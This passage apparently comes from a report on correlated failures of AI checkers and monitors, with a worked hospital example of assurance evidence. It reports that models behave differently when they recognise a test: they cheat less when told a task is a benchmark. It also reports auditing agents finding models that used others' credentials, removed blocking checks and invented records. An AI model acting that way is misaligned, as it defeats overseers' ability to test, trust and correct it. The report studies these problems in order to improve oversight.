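| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot | All miss, with varying difficulty |
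|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If faults only vary in how hard they are to catch, adding reviewers keeps helping, though much less than adding independent ones would. If some faults defeat every reviewer with the same base model, adding more of those reviewers stops helping once only those faults are missed. An example would be malicious text in an invoice that misleads every model in a family. Tests on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the expected miss rates differ only from three reviewers onwards.

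A second copy of Claude, working in a new conversation, can catch faults that the builder forgot to test for, which lowers q. It gives no protection against a false belief stored in the weights that both copies share.

### When a model behaves differently in a test

A model may also pass because it behaves better in tests than in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

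These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked to, but not whether they do so unprompted or then act differently. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models answered honestly, and the study's public transcripts may not resemble any one supplier's traffic. Writing style also affected the results, since judges from all three developers rated real transcripts by Claude models as more realistic than those by other models.

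There is some evidence that models act on this recognition. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and tested the effect of adding a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The figures for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

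Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six OpenAI models respected warnings during their work. All six did worse in the test than in similar real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, mentions of an evaluation appeared in the written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

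What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. When they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because ignoring a planted warning would have been the right response in such a test. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, their results mean that a tester who knows a model has recognised a test can't tell from that alone whether its score is too high or too low.

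If a model behaves differently in use than in tests, so does every copy of it, and the effect on joint failures can be large. Suppose an agent and its monitor run on the same model, and each fails on 1% of requests in tests but 10% in use. Even if the two fail independently under each condition, their joint failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Running them together in tests would not reveal the increase.

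Buying the monitor from another supplier may not solve this problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The testing group Neo Research examined models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

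But two models that recognise tests won't necessarily change their behaviour in the same situations. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The researchers sometimes told a model that its answers might be monitored and sometimes that they would not be. The average gap in how often it followed the rule under these two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps was specific to particular combinations of model and value. The wording of the rules also varied between values, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

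### Which claims behavioural evidence can support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the argument from indistinguishability to AI regulation. They observe that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has only a limited ability to cause a catastrophe. They argue that behavioural tests can't establish these claims, however well testers carry them out, because a model that hides a property during testing "generates the same behavioural record as a model that never had it".

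The paper calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the test to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper's survey of 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents depends partly on the authors' judgement, and they checked only four against the original legal texts.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for narrower claims. It can set limits on bias or on specified kinds of unreliability, and it can show that a model has a capability. For example, a model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have needed a different prompt.

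Tests can't support a claim that an assistant and its monitor share no hidden objective. Joint tests can support the narrower claim that the two rarely fail together, but only if both systems behave the same way in tests and in use. Evaluation awareness weakens that claim, because a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use.

One objection is that aviation and medicine already rely on testing combined with a structured safety argument. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand the likely failures better, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a device will meet. The comparison with aviation may support their case more than they claim, since Butler and Finelli concluded that, even for conventional software, testing can't establish the reliability aviation requires.

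Seth and Sankarapu also say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining the model's internals.

### Making tests more realistic

A model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave differently because of the test. OpenAI wants test environments to be as realistic as possible, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic has called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, because a model's response to a single prompt may not show how it behaves in practice.

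Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much the difference between test and use can matter. Let I be the information, measured in nats, that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test. The probability of any particular behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most

√(2I).

Suppose tests and real requests are equally common, and the model's only clue lets it guess correctly which one it is seeing 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the difference can't exceed about 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 86 points. The best score in *EvalDetectBench*, 0.89, implies correct guesses at least 76% of the time, so the difference could be more than 50 points.

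More realistic tests are therefore valuable for measuring common misbehaviour, but they help much less with claims about rare failures. With a 10-point limit, a model that never failed in tests could still fail on 10% of real requests. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, testers would have to ensure that the model correctly guessed whether it was being tested no more than 50.0005% of the time. The limit is a worst case, and most models may fail far less often, but a test record with no failures doesn't show how often they fail in real use.

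Realism is also hard to maintain. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if its tools return inconsistent answers.

Testers can instead search harder for bad behaviour. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for faults in other models. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user. Such audits reduce the number of defects that could remain hidden. But РБК-Украина notes that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

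### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can examine a model's weights and internal activity get evidence that behavioural tests don't provide, and they can also use this access to improve the tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered internal signals linked to a model's recognition that it is being tested, and found that safety-related behaviour changed. A tester could weaken such a signal and check whether the model still behaves well.

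In a 2025 exercise, teams tried to find an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. The model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its training answers, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. *Diff Mining* (2026) later used a method that compares the scores models assign to possible next words. The method picked out words including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appeared in another of the biases.

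*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar audit of two models. The researchers planted three objectives in each model, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found patterns of internal activity that were 5.2 to 21.8 times stronger when the model pursued a planted objective than in comparison answers. Suppressing these patterns reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero.

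These results show that examining a model's internals can uncover a known kind of defect, but they are weaker evidence about defects that leave the test record unchanged. In the dessert experiment, the researchers already had prompts that made the models reveal their objectives, and looked for the patterns in the resulting answers. An auditor who had never triggered the behaviour would have no such answers to examine. The chocolate bias would also show up in an ordinary behavioural test if someone thought to ask for enough recipes.

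Other methods look for a general sign of deception. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic trials and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such probes would raise about 100 false alarms for each deceptive response. The trials also required access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent testers usually don't have.

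A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a probe may pick up something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could give false assurance. They suggest combining probes with tests that alter parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. Auditors can already run probes and some of the alteration tests in secure hardware on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but they cannot yet run the full set of checks on models with more than about 400 billion.

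Even if these checks agree, the three methods could miss the same defect, and nobody has measured how often they do.

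## What evidence can support a claim about correlated failure

An operator who can't rule out every shared defect can still argue that joint failures are rare enough under stated conditions. Safety engineers set out such a claim and its evidence in an assurance case. In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also ask engineers to list "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt the claim. The engineer then answers each defeater with evidence or changes the claim.

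Suppose a hospital uses AI software to write notes from recordings of consultations. Two AI checkers compare each note with the transcript, and a person reviews any note that either checker flags. The hospital wants to claim that fewer than one in 10,000 serious errors in its notes get past both checkers.

The hospital first has to define a serious error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that two leading models barely agreed on how serious a missing detail was, scoring 0.18 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and different details.

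The limit in the claim also applies to each serious error rather than to each note. If one note in 100 contains a serious error, missing at most one in 10,000 of those errors means that at most one note in a million contains a missed error.

Finally, the hospital states its conditions: the model versions, prompts, note-writing software, and mix of patients and consultations. It adds a rule that a note goes to a person if either checker returns no result, so an outage delays notes instead of letting them through unchecked.

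### What the two checkers share

The hospital lists everything that could make both checkers miss the same error.

| Shared item | How both could miss an error | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both have the same false belief about a drug | Get the model and version in writing |
| Training data | Different models learned the same wrong dose | Test both on doses from an independent source |
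| Prompts | Both prompts leave out a type of error | Compare the prompts with the list of serious errors |
| Retrieval | Both look up an outdated medicine list | Trace every source that each checker consults |
| Hardware | Both run on servers with the same wrong setting | Ask where each model runs |
| Supplier | One update changes both | Require notice of updates |
| Transcript | A misheard dose appears in the transcript and the note | Compare a sample with the recordings |

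Testers can easily overlook errors in the transcript because they often use it as the correct answer. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the note matches the transcript and both checkers pass it. A test scored against the transcript would also count the note as a success.

Some entries will remain unknown, since a supplier may not disclose its training data. The hospital should treat those as shared until it has evidence that they aren't.

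### Testing both on the same errors

By the 3/n rule, the hospital needs about 30,000 serious errors with no joint misses. At one error per 100 notes, it would have to collect 3 million ordinary notes, and someone would have to find the errors that both checkers missed. Planting errors in sound notes takes much less work, because the tester already knows where the errors are.

Planted errors can differ from real ones. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic on a public dataset in which every note is either correct or has exactly one wrong sentence. By contrast, when Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Removing a fact cleanly was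 also hard, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The test also needs an error-free copy of each note, since a checker that flags everything would catch every planted error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) points out that existing datasets contain such pairs, which differ by one sentence, but researchers have not scored them as pairs.

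Results from Fox and colleagues show that the hospital's claim does not hold as it stands. They tested eight AI checker designs and measured how often each scored a flawed note below the sound version of the same note, where 0.5 is chance. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flawed note left something out. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not help much.

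A different procedure helped somewhat. It lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and another caught 24.6%. Even if they never caught the same note, together they would miss at least 38.5%, nearly 4,000 times the hospital's limit. Both failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. About half of the omissions in the test were critical.

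Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, so the hospital can't treat them as a minor exception. It has to exclude them from the claim and find another way to catch them. Human reviewers may be better suited to this, since physicians in another study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

The narrower claim covers only serious errors that add or alter content. The checkers that Fox and colleagues tested would not meet a limit of one in 10,000 for these errors either, so the remaining steps describe the evidence that a hospital with much better checkers would need.

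How the hospital combines the two results also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The hospital avoids losing correct minority answers by sending a note to a person after a single flag, but this also produces more false alarms. The two versions of the fact-listing procedure wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of sound notes, so together they could flag up to 8.9%.

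### Disturbing both at once

In a disturbance test, which engineers call fault injection, the tester causes a fault and watches what happens, whereas passive testing relies on whatever conditions occur. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), fault injection makes failure conditions controllable and repeatable. Testers already use it to delay, duplicate or corrupt network messages, and to alter the responses that AI agents receive.

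Suppose the medicine list that both checkers consult is out of date for one serious error in 2,000. Among 30,000 ordinary tests, the list would be out of date in only about 15. A tester who supplies an old list in 500 tests learns far more about how the checkers perform when the list is out of date. But those tests don't show how often that happens in real use, so the hospital has to get that figure from its own records.

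The disturbance tests need a comparison. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark of 275 runs across five agent systems, with ten types of fault and a fault-free control on the same inputs. The benchmark is meant to measure how well people and tools can diagnose faults, but its design also suits the hospital's tests. The tester would run each note with a correct medicine list, with the same faulty list for both checkers, and with a different faulty list for each checker. The last condition lets the tester separate the harm caused by a faulty list from the harm caused by both checkers sharing it.

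Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) compared shared and separate faults in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They gave eight model services corrupted arithmetic, constraint, extraction and tool-use tasks. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a task. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool, so two services sometimes got the same one. A service succeeded only if it made the exact repair in the required format.

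| | Separate draws | Same corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of eight fail | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% |

Sharing the corruption barely changed the average failure rate, but the number of tasks on which every service failed rose from 77 to 117 out of 1,677. A tester who compared only the services' separate failure rates would have seen almost no change. However, the share of tasks that at least half of the services failed fell slightly.

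The services' failures were far from independent even with separate draws. Given their average failure rate, all eight would have failed on at most 1.5% of tasks if their failures had been independent. Some tasks were probably harder to repair, whichever corruption a service received.

The study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation. The researchers weighted tasks differently from the plan and skipped a required check before collecting data, which the study would have failed. They also calculated the figures in the table after the main analysis, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The 95% interval for the rise in total failure, 0.95 to 3.82 percentage points, is therefore less reliable than it looks. The result is a good reason to run such tests, but the hospital can't use the size of the rise as an estimate for medical checkers.

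The type of disturbance also matters. In Zinner's earlier study, a severe conflict between instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common, while the results for milder shared errors were mostly inconclusive. The hospital therefore has to test the faults its own checkers could encounter.

### Putting a bound on what remains

The results from ordinary and disturbed tests fit together in one formula. Let m₀ be the joint miss rate in ordinary conditions, f the share of serious errors that coincide with the disturbance, and m₁ the joint miss rate when they do. Then

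joint miss rate ≤ m₀ + f × m₁.

The hospital could give half of its one-in-10,000 allowance to each part. To show that m₀ is below one in 20,000, it would need about 60,000 ordinary tests with no joint misses. For the other half, it could show that the medicine list is out of date for fewer than one in 2,000 serious errors, and that both checkers miss the error in fewer than 10% of those cases. Finding at most 35 joint misses in 500 disturbed tests would support the 10% figure.

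If the hospital is 95% confident in each of these three limits, it can be at least 85% confident in the total, because the three 5% doubts could add up to 15%. For 95% confidence overall, it needs stronger evidence for each limit, which raises the number of ordinary tests to about 82,000. Each further disturbance needs its own share of the allowance. The hospital can't set aside a share for a disturbance nobody thought of, so it has to state which ones its claim covers.

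The claim lapses if the hospital or a supplier changes anything that the evidence relied on:

- a checker's model, prompt or threshold for raising a flag
- the medicine list or any other source that the checkers consult
- the servers or cloud service, if the change gives the checkers a new dependency in common
- the note-writing software, or the mix of patients and consultations
- the rule that one flag, or one missing result, sends a note to a person.

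A change in note-writing software may undermine the claim even if the checkers stay the same. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds they had set on their benchmark worked on notes from commercial products. After such a change, the hospital could run the 500 disturbed tests first, since they are quick and might reveal a problem early, but it would still have to repeat the ordinary tests before restoring the claim.

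### A complex channel and a simple one

The hospital needs tens of thousands of tests because it can't multiply the two checkers' miss rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplication is valid. The system has a complex channel that sometimes fails and a channel so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail however long it ran. Either channel can make the system safe by itself.

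Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument is as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it can't fail if the simple channel is perfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. A hard demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail. It does not make the simple channel more likely to be imperfect, because that channel has the same faults, or none, whatever the demand.
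4. For given values of p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the complex channel fails once in 100 demands and the simple one has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Two complex channels that each fail once in 100 demands don't have this guarantee.

The idea arose from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody could plausibly claim was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and did much less.

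The hospital could use the same arrangement for one type of error, prescribing a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. The two AI checkers together would be the complex channel, and a short program that compares drug codes with allergy codes would be the simple one. Showing that the AI checkers jointly miss fewer than one in 100 of these errors would take about 300 tests with no joint misses, instead of 30,000. The rest of the argument would depend on evidence that the program is perfect, such as a mathematical proof or a test of every combination of codes.

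The one-in-10,000 figure is an average that reflects the assessor's uncertainty about whether the program is perfect. There is a 99% chance that it is, in which case the system never misses this type of error, and a 1% chance that it isn't, in which case the system may miss one in 100. Every hospital that installs the same program shares the same outcome.

The result also requires that the engineers define failure correctly and that the two channels share almost nothing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because fuel had stopped reaching them, although other tanks still held plenty. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. The pumping and the alarm both failed because of the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy. The hospital would repeat this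 mistake if its software hid the allergy program's warnings whenever the AI checkers were running.

Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. An assessor who sees the AI checkers fail may suspect that the hospital misunderstood the problem, and then trust the simple program less too. Suppose the assessor thinks that either both probabilities are 0.2% or both are 1.8%, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each probability then averages 1%. Multiplying the averages gives 1 in 10,000, which is too low, because the average of the product is 1.64 in 10,000.

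Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that a fault common to both channels makes the whole system fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. Their example uses one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for P_A and one in 100 for P_B, which gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. They regard these values as plausible for a well-designed system, but acknowledge that nobody had experience of estimating the probability of imperfection.

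With the same C, the hospital's figure rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, above its limit. Halving either P_A or P_B would reduce it to 0.6 in 10,000. But British assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for a whole system. If the hospital's assessor set C at one in 10,000, no improvement to either channel would bring the figure within the limit.

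Even that may be optimistic if the allergy list is unreliable. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medicine information. If the hospital fills its allergy list from such notes, the simple program and the AI checkers will all miss any allergy the list leaves out.

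Passing tests is weak evidence that the simple program is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that a program may pass every test because it is perfect or because it fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even an endless run of passes doesn't raise confidence that it is perfect. They propose claiming instead that the program is "quasi-perfect", meaning it fails too rarely to matter over the system's lifetime. For a reactor system with 100 expected demands in 50 years, a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands gives a 99% chance of no failures over that period.

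### External checks around AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and put checks around them. They think testing is not enough because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they judge that near-complete understanding of AI is infeasible. They therefore recommend defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. Simpler systems guard the AI, and engineers can verify some of these simpler systems by conventional methods.

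This suits the allergy check because the hospital can define exactly what counts as a conflict. Where no simple rule exists, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking a language model's output will often require more AI. They say the checker should differ from the model it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. The operator then needs to test the model and the checker together.

They go further and call the alignment of opaque AI systems intractable, so they would put the effort into using them safely instead. The case for external checks doesn't depend on that judgement. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for those checks to catch, and the checks still help when training has missed something. Evidence from inside the model could also strengthen the argument by revealing defects that the two checkers share.

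### What each safeguard removes

Operators often list several safeguards as if each one reduced every risk. They protect against different shared causes.

| Safeguard | What it removes or limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Spread of a bad update, if someone notices in time | Defects already in every copy, later triggers, shared services |
| Monitoring | Duration of failures that the monitor can detect | The initial harm, and errors that the monitor also misses |
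| Different suppliers | Shared weights and updates, if the underlying models differ | Similar training data, the same cloud service, medicine list or transcript |
| Non-AI fallback | Faults in the models and their training | Wrong records, power cuts, limited capacity |

A staged release gives an update to a few users before everyone else. It would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, because a crashed computer is obvious. A missed medical error is much less visible. Suppose an update raises the joint miss rate to one in 100, and the first stage covers notes with 500 serious errors. The checkers would jointly miss about five. If staff review a random 5% of unflagged notes and spot every error in them, they have only a 22% chance of finding at least one of those misses. They would need a first stage with about 6,000 serious errors to have a 95% chance.

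Monitoring therefore has to include notes that neither checker flagged. Counting disagreements between the checkers takes less work, but it would not reveal the errors that both miss, just as it would not have in McDonnell and colleagues' network-security system. The monitor also needs a different base model and data centre from the checkers.

Using different suppliers is worth testing, but it doesn't remove causes of failure outside the models. Zinner predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would separate their failures more than replacing one model service with another. Two experiments contradicted this prediction, which gives some support to changing the model. However, the replacements changed several things besides the supplier, so the experiments don't isolate the supplier's effect. At the hospital, a second supplier would not prevent failures caused by a medicine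 list that both checkers read.

A fallback that doesn't use AI removes the most shared causes of failure, but it still has to differ from the main system in ways that keep both from failing together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were not diverse. The allergy program avoids the AI checkers' mistakes about drugs, but it still needs a correct list, electricity and a working connection to the prescribing system.

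Human reviewers can catch more kinds of error, including omissions, but they can check only a limited number of notes. If the hospital produces 2,000 notes a day and its staff can review 200, an outage of both checkers leaves 1,800 notes unchecked on the first day. The hospital needs to decide in advance which notes staff will review first, and whether doctors may act on the others before anyone has checked them.
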